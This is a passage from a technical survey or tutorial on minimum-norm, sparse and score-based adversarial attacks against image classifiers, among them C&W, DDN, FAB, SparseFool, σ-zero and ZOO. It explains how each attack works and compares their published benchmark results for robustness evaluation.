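Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually needs fewer than three iterations, although each requires a gradient for every class the attack considers. On one CIFAR-10 network, its average perturbation had 2.3% of the ℓ2 length of the image, compared with 2.4% for L-BFGS and 12% for FGSM. DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image on a laptop, L-BFGS more than 50 seconds and FGSM 0.18 seconds. The size comparison is a little unfair to FGSM, which is not designed to keep the ℓ2 length small and used one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. Under ℓ∞, the norm FGSM is designed for, its perturbations were still three times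 as large as DeepFool's.

DeepFool does much worse on models trained to resist attacks. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, ran it on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network. With perturbations limited to an ℓ2 norm of 1.5, the network's accuracy was 93.1% against DeepFool alone, but 67.3% when they took the best result of three attacks for each image.

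### Carlini and Wagner: distance and error in one sum

The attack of Carlini and Wagner, usually called C&W, goes back to the L-BFGS idea of minimising a sum, but changes nearly every part of it. In its untargeted form, the ℓ2 version minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c·max(margin, −κ)

where the margin is that of the altered image. The constant c now weights the error term, whereas in the L-BFGS formula it weighted the distance. A targeted attack replaces the margin with the largest other logit minus the logit of the target class.

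The confidence parameter κ sets how far past the boundary the image should go. Once the margin falls to −κ, the second term stops changing, and the optimiser can lower the objective only by shortening the perturbation. With κ = 0, which Carlini and Wagner use for measuring distances, the search ends at the boundary. A larger κ gives a longer perturbation and a more confident error, which helps when the image should also fool a different model.

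Logits change much more evenly than probabilities during the search, so one value of c can suit all of it. Carlini and Wagner measured the gradient of a loss based on the target's probability at about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the adversarial one. With that loss, a c large enough to get the optimiser moving is about half a million times too large at the end, and the distance has little effect on the optimisation.

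The attack also has to keep every value between 0 and 1. Clipping after each step can confuse optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, so C&W replaces each value of the altered image with a function of a new variable w:

x' = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, x' is valid for any w. For example, w = 0 gives 0.5 and w = 3 gives 0.9975. The attack then optimises w without constraints, using Adam, a common optimiser that adapts its step size to each variable.

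### Why the search over c is expensive

The same linear example, with its margin of 0.7 and weights of length 2.29, shows what c does. If the perturbation has length s and points in the best direction, the sum to minimise is

s² + c·max(0.7 − 2.29s, 0)

Before the boundary, increasing the perturbation's length s lowers the objective only while 2s is less than 2.29c. With c = 0.2, the optimiser therefore stops at s = 0.23, short of the boundary at 0.31, and the attack fails. The attack succeeds once c reaches about 0.27.

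In this linear case, the minimum is in the same place for any larger c. In a network, a large c makes the first steps follow the direction that reduces the margin fastest, and the search can end at a more distant boundary point. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works. They try a value, run the whole optimisation, then raise c if the attack failed or lower it if it succeeded.

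No single value works for all images. Rony and colleagues found that the best c for MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. So the search has to be repeated for each image, and its cost multiplies:

- One optimisation takes 10,000 steps, or 20,000 passes.
- Trying 20 values of c takes 200,000 steps, or 400,000 passes.
- Aiming at each of the nine wrong classes of CIFAR-10 takes 1.8 million steps, or 3.6 million passes.

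A PGD run of 100 steps takes 200 passes, so even the untargeted C&W attack takes as much computation as 2,000 such runs. Many of its steps are often unnecessary. Carlini and Wagner reported that Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps 92% of the time. Cutting the steps much further weakens the attack. When Rony and colleagues limited C&W to 100 steps with one fixed c, tuned for each dataset, its average perturbation on ImageNet rose from 0.47 to 0.99. In targeted attacks on MNIST, the same limit reduced success against the hardest class from 100% to 31.7%.

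C&W's pixel values must be rounded at the end, because image files store only whole brightness levels. The perturbations are so small that rounding can undo the misclassification. When it does, Carlini and Wagner change pixel values one level at a time until the image is misclassified again.

### What C&W achieved

On ordinary networks, Carlini and Wagner reported that their attack (C&W) had a 100% success rate, with average ℓ2 distances of 0.17 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 on ImageNet, compared with 0.85 and 0.91 for DeepFool. The CIFAR-10 gap is probably an artefact of their having written their own version of DeepFool. When Rony and colleagues repeated the comparison with a library version, on a network of the same design, they got 0.154 for C&W and 0.180 for DeepFool. On the same type of ImageNet network, DeepFool had the smaller distance, at 0.380 compared with 0.469 for C&W, although it failed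 on 1.5% of the images.

C&W has a smaller advantage under ℓ∞. Gradient descent on the ℓ∞ norm reduces only the largest pixel change, so another can grow and the descent starts to oscillate. C&W instead penalises every change above a threshold τ, and lowers τ by 10% each time all the changes fit below it. For random target classes on CIFAR-10, C&W gave an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.013. Repeated FGSM steps with a search over ε gave 0.014 and were about ten times as fast.

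The attack became famous for defeating defensive distillation. This defence trains one network normally, except that the network divides its logits by a temperature, such as 100, before the softmax. It then trains a second network of the same shape to reproduce the first one's probabilities at the same temperature. In use, the second network skips the division. In early tests, the defence cut the success rate of an existing attack from 95% to 0.5%. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it also worked against FGSM.

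Dropping the division makes the logits about 100 times as large. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. With logits this large, the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, as in the overconfident models described above. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), which appeared in the same month as Papernot and McDaniel's report, Carlini and Wagner scaled the logits back down and made two other small changes to an existing attack. The modified attack made the network assign the chosen wrong class to 96.4% of MNIST images. The C&W attack followed in August. It works on logits, so it needed no such correction, and it succeeded on every image under ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

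Distillation had some benefit that the success rate doesn't show, because attacks needed larger perturbations. For random targets, the average ℓ2 distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner call the benefit marginal, which is fair for a defence meant to stop attacks altogether, but the CIFAR-10 distance nearly doubled.

### Adjusting the length during the run

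Most faster attacks save time by getting rid of the outer search over c. Rony and colleagues' attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), has no c at all. The gradient decides only the direction of the perturbation, and a simple rule sets its length ε, which starts at 1:

1. Compute the cross-entropy gradient, scale it to the current step length, and add it to the perturbation.
2. If the image was misclassified before this step, reduce ε by 5%. Otherwise increase ε by 5%.
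3. Rescale the perturbation to length ε.
4. Clip the image to the valid range and round it to whole brightness levels.

The step length shrinks from 1 to 0.01 during the run, and the attack returns the closest misclassified image it found. Near the boundary, ε alternates between slightly too large and slightly too small while the direction keeps improving. The 5% adjustment is large enough for 100 reductions to take ε from 1 to about 0.006, roughly the size of changing one value by one brightness level.

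Rony and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset, using networks without adversarial training. "Gradients" is the average number of gradient computations per image.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, mean ℓ2 | Gradients | ImageNet, mean ℓ2 | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W, up to 9 × 10,000 steps | 0.154 | 36,009 | 0.469 | 21,309 |
| C&W, up to 100 steps, fixed c | 0.173 | 91 | 0.986 | 48 |
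| DeepFool | 0.180 | 25 | 0.380 | 41 |
| DDN, 100 steps | 0.150 | 100 | 0.383 | 100 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 0.148 | 1,000 | 0.362 | 1,000 |

For the 1,000 ImageNet images, C&W took more than 35 hours, while DDN with 100 steps took less than ten minutes. C&W found slightly smaller perturbations on MNIST, with an average distance of 1.40, compared with 1.46 for DDN after 100 steps. Going from 100 to 1,000 steps improved DDN's results by only 1% to 6%.

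DeepFool looks surprisingly good on ImageNet. Its median distance, which counts failures as very large distances, was 0.27, while DDN's was 0.32 even after 1,000 steps. Rounding may partly explain this, because Rony and colleagues mention it only for DDN, and a perturbation of length 0.3 spread evenly over an ImageNet image changes each value by only about 0.15 of a brightness level. DeepFool did not have this advantage on adversarially trained networks. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, its median was 0.96 and DDN's was 0.59.

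DDN works only for ℓ2. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, 2021) introduced the Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), which applies a similar idea to ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. FMN treats ε as an upper limit on the perturbation's size. According to *HO-FMN* (2024), it starts with no perturbation and no limit, then alternates between two steps. One adjusts ε, reducing it as long as the image is misclassified. The other moves the perturbation towards an error and projects it back within ε. Until FMN finds its first error, it sets ε with DeepFool's estimate, the margin divided by the size of the gradient.

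According to Pintor, FMN found smaller perturbations in less time than earlier ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, and was about as good as the best ℓ2 attacks. Pintor also describes it as insensitive to its settings, but *HO-FMN* tunes those settings automatically, which suggests that better settings could still improve the attack.

Measuring distances with APGD takes several runs. Narrowing an image's threshold down to one brightness level in a range of 32 takes five, or 1,000 passes at 100 iterations each. In 2026 Scionis and colleagues introduced APGD_min, which does the search within a single run:

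1. It estimates the distance to the boundary from the first gradient and uses this as the initial radius for that image.
2. After each success it shrinks the radius towards the size of the best perturbation so far. After each failure it expands the radius.
3. It scales the step size with the radius, so that a step always covers a similar fraction of the allowed region.
4. When it halves the step size at a checkpoint, it goes back to the closest adversarial image so far, not to the point with the highest loss.

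APGD_min works with the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Scionis and colleagues tested it as part of a group of attacks and did not report its distances separately, so the evidence of its performance is indirect.

### Adjusting the constant during the run

Another way to avoid restarting the optimisation for each c is to change c while it runs. The problem is to minimise the distance subject to the condition that the margin is not positive. The standard tool for such problems is the Lagrangian, which adds the condition to the objective with a multiplier λ:

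distance + λ·margin

This looks like the C&W sum, but λ is now a variable. It rises while the image is still correctly classified, putting more weight on causing an error, and falls once the image is well past the boundary, putting more weight on the distance. In the linear example above, λ would settle at about 0.27, the value that C&W finds by trial and error.

If λ changes too sharply, the image moves back and forth across the boundary. The Augmented Lagrangian Method for Adversarial attacks (ALMA) counters this by adding a penalty that grows the further the image is from meeting the condition, and it adjusts both the penalty and λ for each image. Scionis and colleagues use ALMA for the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms.

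Primal-Dual Gradient Descent (PDGD), an ℓ2 attack, alternates between changing the perturbation to lower the sum and updating λ. The other norms are harder because they have kinks where the gradient is undefined or unhelpful, which is also why C&W oscillated under ℓ∞. Primal-Dual Proximal Gradient Descent (PDPGD) therefore uses the gradient only for the margin and handles the norm with a separate formula, called a proximal step. For ℓ1, this formula moves every change towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero. PDPGD covers all four norms, and the proximal step makes the most visible difference for sparse perturbations.

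### Staying close to the boundary

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) by Croce and Hein extends DeepFool by biasing each step toward the original image. Like DeepFool, it linearises the boundary at each iteration and picks the nearest class. It then projects both the current point and the original image onto the estimated boundary and moves to a weighted average of the two projections. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the original image's projection gets a weight of at most 0.1.

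In the example with the curved boundary, DeepFool's first step reached (0.5, 0.5), where it estimated the boundary as the line b = 0.75. Projecting the current point onto this line gives (0.5, 0.75), where DeepFool stopped. Projecting the original image gives (0, 0.75). FAB gives this second projection a weight of 0.1 and moves to (0.45, 0.75), which is 0.875 from the original image instead of 0.90 and leaves a margin of only 0.0025 to overcome.

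FAB adds a small overshoot to cross the boundary. When the label changes, it records the image, moves 10% of the way back towards the original and continues from there, so it can reach the boundary again at a closer point. Its projections account exactly for the valid range of pixel values, while DeepFool clips the values afterwards. Each iteration needs two forward passes and one backward pass, so a run of 100 iterations takes about 300 passes. Computing gradients for all 1,000 ImageNet classes is slow, so Croce and Hein recommend a version for that dataset that uses the boundary with one chosen class at a time.

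FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying all logits by a constant does not affect it. On one CIFAR-10 defence with badly scaled logits, PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 90.2% and FAB left it at 0.3%. The difference was also dramatic on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which they had trained for ℓ∞, when Croce and Hein attacked it under an ℓ2 budget of 2:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
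|---|---|
| DeepFool | 91.6% |
| C&W, 40 values of c, 10,000 steps each | 64.4% |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 57.8% |
| FAB, 1 start | 15.6% |
| FAB, 10 restarts | 1.8% |
| FAB, 100 restarts | 0.2% |

FAB's restarts helped on this network, but C&W's very large number of steps did not. This network is an extreme case, though. On the CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein trained for ℓ∞, the average ℓ2 distances for FAB and C&W were almost equal, at 0.73 and 0.74, compared with 0.96 for DeepFool.

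Under ℓ∞ the results are mixed. FAB with one start reduced that CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 23.8% at 8/255, while PGD with 100 restarts reduced it to 29.6%. This PGD used cross-entropy, and with another loss it might have done as well as FAB. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network at ε = 0.35, PGD reduced accuracy to 13.8% and FAB to 23.8%, with 100 restarts each. On Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes, PGD was stronger on average by 0.9 points under ℓ∞ and 1.5 points under ℓ2.

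The Brendel-Bethge attack, from *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, which may be far from the original, and finds a point on the decision boundary along the line between the two. It then moves along the boundary in steps. At each step, it uses the gradient to estimate the boundary's local direction, then solves a small optimisation problem to find the nearby valid point on the estimated boundary that is closest to the original image. Because it uses the gradient only to estimate this direction, it does not need to increase a loss by following gradients from the original image, where masked gradients often do the most harm. However, it needs a misclassified starting image and more computation outside the network at each step.

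The boundary projection attack in *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) divides the work in a similar way. It reaches the boundary quickly, then uses the remaining steps to move along it and reduce the distance to the original image. Zhang and colleagues argue that papers should report speed together with distance, because an iterative attack can always find a better solution with more time.

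### Choosing for ℓ2 and ℓ∞

These papers used different networks, images and step limits, so their distances cannot be combined into one ranking. Scionis and colleagues provide the best guide to which newer attacks work best in combination. They used an algorithm to distribute a fixed number of passes among seven attacks, always choosing the addition that brought the most improvement per pass on 17 robust models. The seven did not include DeepFool, C&W, FAB or the Brendel-Bethge attack. An attack that received no passes may have been good but redundant, as DDN perhaps was under ℓ2.

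| Norm | Passes per image | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | about 200 | DDN, 100 steps |
| ℓ2 | about 1,000 | ALMA, one run of 500 steps |
| ℓ2 | 4,000 to 12,000 | ALMA, PDGD with restarts, and APGD_min |
| ℓ∞ | up to about 1,000 | FMN, one run |
| ℓ∞ | 4,000 to 12,000 | APGD_min with cross-entropy and DLR, many restarts, and one run of FMN |

Under ℓ2, the algorithm allocated a full run of 1,000 passes to ALMA even when the total was only 4,000. With 12,000 passes, it allocated about half to PDGD, mostly for restarts and for runs aimed at particular classes. Under ℓ∞, it allocated 3,200 of the first 4,000 passes to APGD_min and 800 to FMN. It never restarted FMN, so further runs of FMN seem to add little after the first. With 12,000 passes, it also allocated 3,500 to PDPGD.

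DeepFool is still useful for quickly checking an ordinary network, but not for judging a defence. C&W is mainly useful for comparing results with older papers. FAB is worth including in a larger ℓ2 test, particularly if restarts keep lowering the accuracy or PGD's result changes when the logits are rescaled.

A fixed-budget attack is still better for testing only whether a model meets one stated ε under ℓ∞. At the usual ℓ∞ budgets, Scionis and colleagues' combined attacks with 12,000 passes left accuracy 0.2 points higher on average than AutoAttack did on 13 models set aside for testing. At the usual ℓ2 budgets, they left it 1.5 points lower, so under ℓ2 a tester can measure accuracy across perturbation sizes without using a weaker attack at the usual budget.

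## Changing only a few pixels

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks above usually change nearly every value in an image by a small amount. An attacker can also change a few pixels by a large amount, as dead pixels in a camera or dirt on a windscreen would. A model that resists the first kind of attack may not resist the second. In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2019) attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which was trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. Changing at most 15 of the 784 pixels reduced its accuracy to 0%, while the same attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 9.2%.

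### Why a count is hard to minimise

The ℓ0 norm counts how many values changed, so changing a value by 0.001 adds as much to the count as changing it by 1. The gradient of the count is therefore zero wherever it exists, and gradient descent can't use it to find which changes to undo. Trying every combination of pixels is also impractical, because a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and there are about nine trillion ways to choose five of them.

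Many attacks therefore minimise the ℓ1 norm instead of ℓ0. Each unit of change adds the same amount to the ℓ1 norm, so the norm is smallest when all the change goes to the value with the most effect. In the linear example with weights (2, −1, 0.5), the ℓ1 solution changed only one value, so it was also optimal under ℓ0. The ℓ2 norm depends on the square of each change, which favours spreading the change over many values.

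The ℓ1 solution can push a pixel value outside its valid range. If the margin in that example were 1.2 instead of 0.7, the ℓ1 solution would lower the first value by 0.6, from 0.5 to −0.1, which is below the minimum of 0. Clipping the value to 0 would leave a margin of 0.2, so the attack would fail. A search that takes the range into account would lower the first value by 0.5 and then raise the second by slightly more than 0.2. Attacks that change every value a little rarely have this problem.

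Papers also differ in whether they count pixels or colour values, and a budget of 24 colour values can cover from 8 to 24 pixels. Croce and Hein count pixels, while the σ-zero results below are given in colour values.

### JSMA: choosing pixels in pairs

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, builds up a perturbation two pixels at a time. It aims at a chosen class t:

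1. Compute how fast the logit of every class changes with every pixel. This table of derivatives is the Jacobian.
2. For each pair of pixels, add up the two derivatives for class t to get α, and the derivatives for all other classes to get β.
3. Discard pairs unless α is positive and β is negative. Among the rest, pick the pair with the largest value of −αβ.
4. Set both pixels to full brightness and exclude them from further changes.
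5. Repeat until the label is t or the attack reaches its limit on changed pixels.

The attack uses pairs of pixels because few single pixels meet both conditions. Papernot and colleagues give an example in which one pixel has derivatives of 5 for the target class and 0.1 for the other classes, and another has −0.5 and −6. Neither pixel qualifies alone, but the pair does, because their derivatives sum to α = 4.5 for the target and β = −5.9 for the other classes.

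Papernot and colleagues used JSMA to try to get each of 30,000 MNIST digits misclassified as each of the nine wrong digits. It succeeded 97.1% of the time, taking less than a second per image and changing 32 pixels on average when it succeeded. A version that darkened pixels instead of brightening them succeeded only 64.7% of the time. JSMA never undoes a change, so a pixel changed early still counts toward the total even if the change later turns out to be unnecessary.

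JSMA searches all pairs of pixels at every iteration, which takes a great deal of computation for large images. An MNIST digit has about 307,000 pairs, while a 224×224 photograph has about 1.26 billion. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) left JSMA out of its ImageNet tests for this reason.

### Changing one pixel by trial and error

With only one pixel to change, an attacker has to find just five numbers, two for its position and three for its colour. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, search for them with differential evolution, a method that needs the model's class probabilities but no gradients:

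1. Start with 400 random candidates, each consisting of a position and a colour.
2. For each candidate, make a rival by combining three randomly chosen candidates.
3. Keep whichever of the two gives the target class the higher probability.
4. Repeat for up to 100 rounds.

The best-known results, success rates of 63.5% to 72.9% on three networks, come from a version of CIFAR-10 on the competition website Kaggle. They overstate the danger because many of those images contain noise or other alterations, and the test included images that the networks already misclassified. Random one-pixel changes succeeded on 15.6% to 49.7% of the Kaggle images. On original CIFAR-10 images that the networks classified correctly, the attack succeeded on 22.6% to 35.2%. On ImageNet, it succeeded on 16.0% of 150 images against AlexNet, an early network with only 57.3% accuracy.

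Altering one pixel can often change the label, but the search is slow. Su and colleagues needed 12,400 to 25,600 queries per image on average.

### SparseFool: the ℓ1 route

SparseFool uses DeepFool to find a nearby point on the decision boundary, then treats the boundary as flat there. It reaches this flat boundary by changing one value at a time, starting with the value with the largest weight. If that value hits the end of its range, SparseFool leaves it there and moves on to the next, as in the example with a margin of 1.2. Real boundaries curve, so the label may not change on the first attempt. If it doesn't, SparseFool repeats the procedure from the new point. The attack's one setting, λ, controls how far past the boundary it aims. A larger λ makes the attack faster and more reliable but changes more pixels.

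Keeping pixel values within the valid range during the search makes a large difference. Modas and colleagues first tried an ℓ1 version of DeepFool that ignored this range. It fooled an ImageNet network on almost every image, but after they clipped the results to valid values, only 13% still fooled the network.

They compared SparseFool with JSMA and the one-pixel attack, letting the one-pixel attack change more pixels until it succeeded. The table converts their median percentages into pixel counts.

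| Attack | MNIST, pixels | Seconds | CIFAR-10, pixels | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 13 | 0.14 | 13 | 0.69 |
| JSMA, random target | 38 | 0.66 | 40 | 8.73 |
| One-pixel attack, extended | 74 | 310 | 2 | 167 |

Success was at least 95.7% throughout. The one-pixel attack found far smaller perturbations than SparseFool on CIFAR-10 but took about 240 times as long. Modas and colleagues ran it on only 100 images. On four ImageNet networks, SparseFool succeeded on every image by changing a median of 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels, and took 5 to 10 seconds. Random changes to the same number of values succeeded on at most 18.2% of images.

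Croce and Hein got a similar median of 12 pixels with their own version of SparseFool on another CIFAR-10 network. But their black-box attack CornerSearch needed a median of only 2, so SparseFool's perturbations are far from minimal. The ℓ0 version of C&W needed 11 pixels and JSMA needed 47. CornerSearch first tries extreme colours at each pixel, then combines the most effective changes.

### PGD with a limit on the number of pixels

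PGD can work under any budget as long as there is a way to project a point back into it. For ℓ0 this is easy. PGD-ℓ0, also from Croce and Hein, takes a gradient step, clips every pixel to the valid range, keeps the k most important changes and restores all other pixels to their original colours. It ranks each pixel by

gain = ‖proposed − original‖² − ‖proposed − clipped‖²

where the original colour is that of the unaltered image, the proposed colour is the result of the gradient step, and the clipped colour is the proposed one moved into the valid range. If the proposed colour is valid, the gain is simply the squared change from the original. If clipping cuts the change back, the gain is smaller.

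PGD-ℓ0 needs a separate run for each pixel limit k. Croce and Hein used ten restarts of 20 iterations, or 400 passes. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, changing at most 10 pixels reduced accuracy to 22.6% with PGD-ℓ0, 57.6% with SparseFool and 10.8% with CornerSearch. PGD-ℓ0 did worse on Restricted ImageNet, where it succeeded on 39.3% of images with 100 pixels, compared with 49.4% for SparseFool and 64.0% for CornerSearch.

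The MNIST network from the start of this section shows the risk of relying on these gradient attacks. At the same limit of 15 pixels, SparseFool left its accuracy at 96.0% and PGD-ℓ0 left it at 60.0%, while CornerSearch reduced it to zero. However, CornerSearch took about 55 times as long as SparseFool on the ImageNet images.

### σ-zero: a count with a gradient

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth function that gradient descent can reduce. Their attack minimises

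max(margin, 0) + (1/d)·Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

where d is the number of colour values and σ is 0.001. (They also add 1 while the label is correct, which does not affect the gradient.) Each term in the sum is close to 1 for a large change and 0 for no change. A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. Enlarging an already large change therefore costs almost nothing, while small changes are worth removing.

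Once the image is misclassified, the first term is zero and the attack only tries to reduce the count. If the label becomes correct again, the attack also optimizes the margin again. This avoids C&W's search for a constant to balance the two goals.

The smooth count alone would leave tiny changes in every value, each of which counts fully under the real ℓ0 norm. σ-zero removes them with a threshold τ that adapts to each image:

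1. Compute the gradient of the sum above and scale it so that its largest entry is 1 or −1.
2. Take a step against the gradient and clip the image to the valid range.
3. Set every change smaller than τ to zero.
4. If the image is now misclassified, raise τ slightly so that more changes disappear. Otherwise lower it.
5. Shrink the step size and repeat, keeping the misclassified image with the fewest changed values.

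The threshold starts at 0.3, so at first only large changes survive. Its adjustments shrink with the step size.

The comparison below allowed 1,000 iterations per attack. The CIFAR-10 network was adversarially trained and the ImageNet one was not.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, median values changed | Seconds | ImageNet, median values changed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD (an ℓ1 attack, described below) | 90 | 1.92 | 460 | 4.13 |
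| FMN | 26 | 0.59 | 12 | 0.73 |
| Brendel-Bethge | 16 | 4.68 | 7 | 231.67 |
| σ-zero | 11 | 0.73 | 5 | 1.18 |

All four attacks eventually succeeded on every image. EAD used about 5,700 passes on CIFAR-10 and 2,700 on ImageNet, and the others used about 2,000. Images that the network already misclassified count as needing no changes, which lowers all the medians.

Cinà and colleagues also tested SparseFool on this CIFAR-10 network, where it succeeded on only 56% of images and the median number of values changed was 3,072, the total in an image. These results differ so much from those of Modas and colleagues and of Croce and Hein that the library version or its settings probably caused them, so they are not good evidence against the method.

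With a fixed budget of 24 values on the same network, σ-zero succeeded on 77.1% of images, compared with 66.4% for the fixed-budget attack from *Sparse-PGD* (2024) and 38.2% for the older PGD-ℓ0. Each attack was allowed 1,000 iterations, while *Sparse-PGD* used up to 10,000 in its own tests. σ-zero remained competitive when Cinà and colleagues allowed up to 5,000, but on one network trained to resist ℓ1 attacks, the Sparse-PGD attack was slightly ahead even at 1,000. σ-zero also led the ℓ0 attacks in the AttackBench ranking.

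### Attacks with an ℓ1 budget

ℓ1 is also a budget in its own right, which allows a few large changes, many small ones or a mixture. The elastic-net attack (EAD), from Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, adds an ℓ1 term to the C&W objective:

c·max(margin, −κ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

With β = 0, this is C&W. EAD handles the ℓ1 term with a proximal step, as PDPGD does. After each gradient step on the other two terms, it moves every change towards zero by β. With β = 0.01, a change of 0.03 becomes 0.02 and a change of 0.008 becomes 0. EAD then clips the image to the valid range. Chen and colleagues first tried C&W's tanh substitution instead, but changing β then had little effect on the result.

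A perturbation with a small ℓ1 norm can still change many values. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist ℓ1 attacks, EAD changed a median of 800 values, compared with 32 for σ-zero.

PGD takes less computation than EAD but needs adapting for ℓ1. The steepest step under ℓ1 changes only the value with the largest gradient, so plain PGD needs many steps. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh introduced the sparse ℓ1 descent attack (SLIDE), which changes a fixed share of the values at each step, by default the 1% with the largest gradients (about 31 values on CIFAR-10). They found it competitive with EAD, which takes more computation.

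The best share for SLIDE depends on the model. *Mind the box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) tested five settings on 12 CIFAR-10 models, and the default was best on only eight. The paper's own attack, APGD-ℓ1, adjusts the share as it runs. With the same 100 iterations, it beat the best of the five SLIDE settings on 11 of the 12 models. On the other model, which is known for heavy gradient masking, a black-box attack did best.

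APGD-ℓ1 also projects onto the ℓ1 budget and the pixel range together. Suppose two values start at 0.9 and 0.5, the ℓ1 budget is 0.5, and the proposed step would raise them by 0.8 and 0.6. Projecting onto the ℓ1 budget alone reduces these changes to 0.35 and 0.15. But the first value can rise by only 0.1 before reaching the maximum of 1, so clipping leaves changes of 0.1 and 0.15, which use only half the budget. The joint projection uses the full budget, with changes of 0.1 and 0.4. It reduces the size of every proposed change by the same amount λ, stopping at zero, then clips each change to keep the pixel value in range. A simple search finds the λ that makes the sizes of the clipped changes add up to the budget. In this example, λ is 0.2.

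### Limiting the size of each change as well

ℓ1 attacks tend to concentrate their budget on a few values, but they may not need to. Modas and colleagues had already limited how far SparseFool could change each value, and found that raising the limit beyond about 25 brightness levels made the perturbations hardly any sparser.

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested whether ℓ1 attacks need large changes to individual values in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* They ran APGD-ℓ1, SLIDE and the ℓ1 version of FMN with a fixed ℓ1 budget of 4 for CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet, and capped the change to any one value. For each of the 18 combinations of the three attacks and six standard models, they looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the attack's uncapped success. That cap was never above 32/255, and for APGD-ℓ1 on one model it was 2/255. At these caps,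 the attacks kept a median of 97% of their uncapped success, while the largest change to any one value fell by a median of 80%.

The 97% partly follows from how the caps were chosen, so it is less informative than how tight the caps could be. On an ImageNet network, for example, APGD-ℓ1 succeeded on 89.0% of images without a cap and 85.0% with a cap of 4/255.

The attack has to enforce the cap during the search. On a CIFAR-10 network, Shirian and colleagues found that FMN succeeded 91.9% of the time when the search enforced a cap of 16/255, but only 3.8% of the time when they clipped finished perturbations to that cap. This gap of 88 percentage points is the largest they report, and the gap for APGD-ℓ1 was 45 points. Clipping discards part of the perturbation, while a capped search can use the same budget on other values.

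Two features of the study make the retained success harder to interpret. SLIDE used its original projection when uncapped and the exact joint projection when capped, so its results mix the effect of the cap with that of a better projection. The uncapped attacks were also sometimes weak. On an ImageNet vision transformer, APGD-ℓ1 succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. A perfect search could not succeed more often with a cap than without one, so the uncapped search must have missed many adversarial examples.

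Results on adversarially trained models were more mixed. On a CIFAR-10 model trained for ℓ1, APGD-ℓ1 kept 97% of its success with a cap of 32/255, but it succeeded on fewer than 9% of images even without a cap. On two models trained for ℓ∞, no cap tested preserved 95% of APGD-ℓ1's success. This may be because ℓ∞ training makes a model resist small changes everywhere, so large changes to a few values fool it more easily. SLIDE met the 95% target on those two models with caps of 64/255 and 4/255, so the right cap depends on the attack as well as the model.

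## Attacking with only the model's confidence scores

Some image services keep their model's weights private but let anyone submit an image and see a score for each class. The one-pixel attack and CornerSearch need only this access, but they change only a few pixels. Under an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limit, an attack may change nearly every pixel value, and the attacker has no gradient to show whether to raise or lower each one. Score-based attacks differ mainly in how many queries they need to work this out.

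An attacker who sees only the class probabilities can compute the margin between two logits exactly, unless the service rounds the probabilities. The logarithm of a class's probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for every class, so the difference between two log probabilities equals the difference between the two logits.

### Measuring one value at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, used this margin to build a black-box version of the C&W attack. Where C&W computes a gradient, ZOO estimates it by finite differences:

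slope for value i ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here f is the function the attack minimises, eᵢ changes only value i, and h is 0.0001. Each slope needs two queries. Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, takes 299×299 colour images, which have 268,203 values, so one full gradient needs 536,406 queries. A white-box attack gets the same gradient from two passes.

ZOO therefore estimates only part of the gradient at a time. It picks 128 values at random, estimates their slopes with 256 queries and updates them immediately. For large images, it also searches for a perturbation of only 32×32 pixels, or 3,072 values, and enlarges it to fit the image. If that is too coarse, the attack increases the size to 64×64 and then 128×128, and picks values more often from regions where the perturbation is already large.

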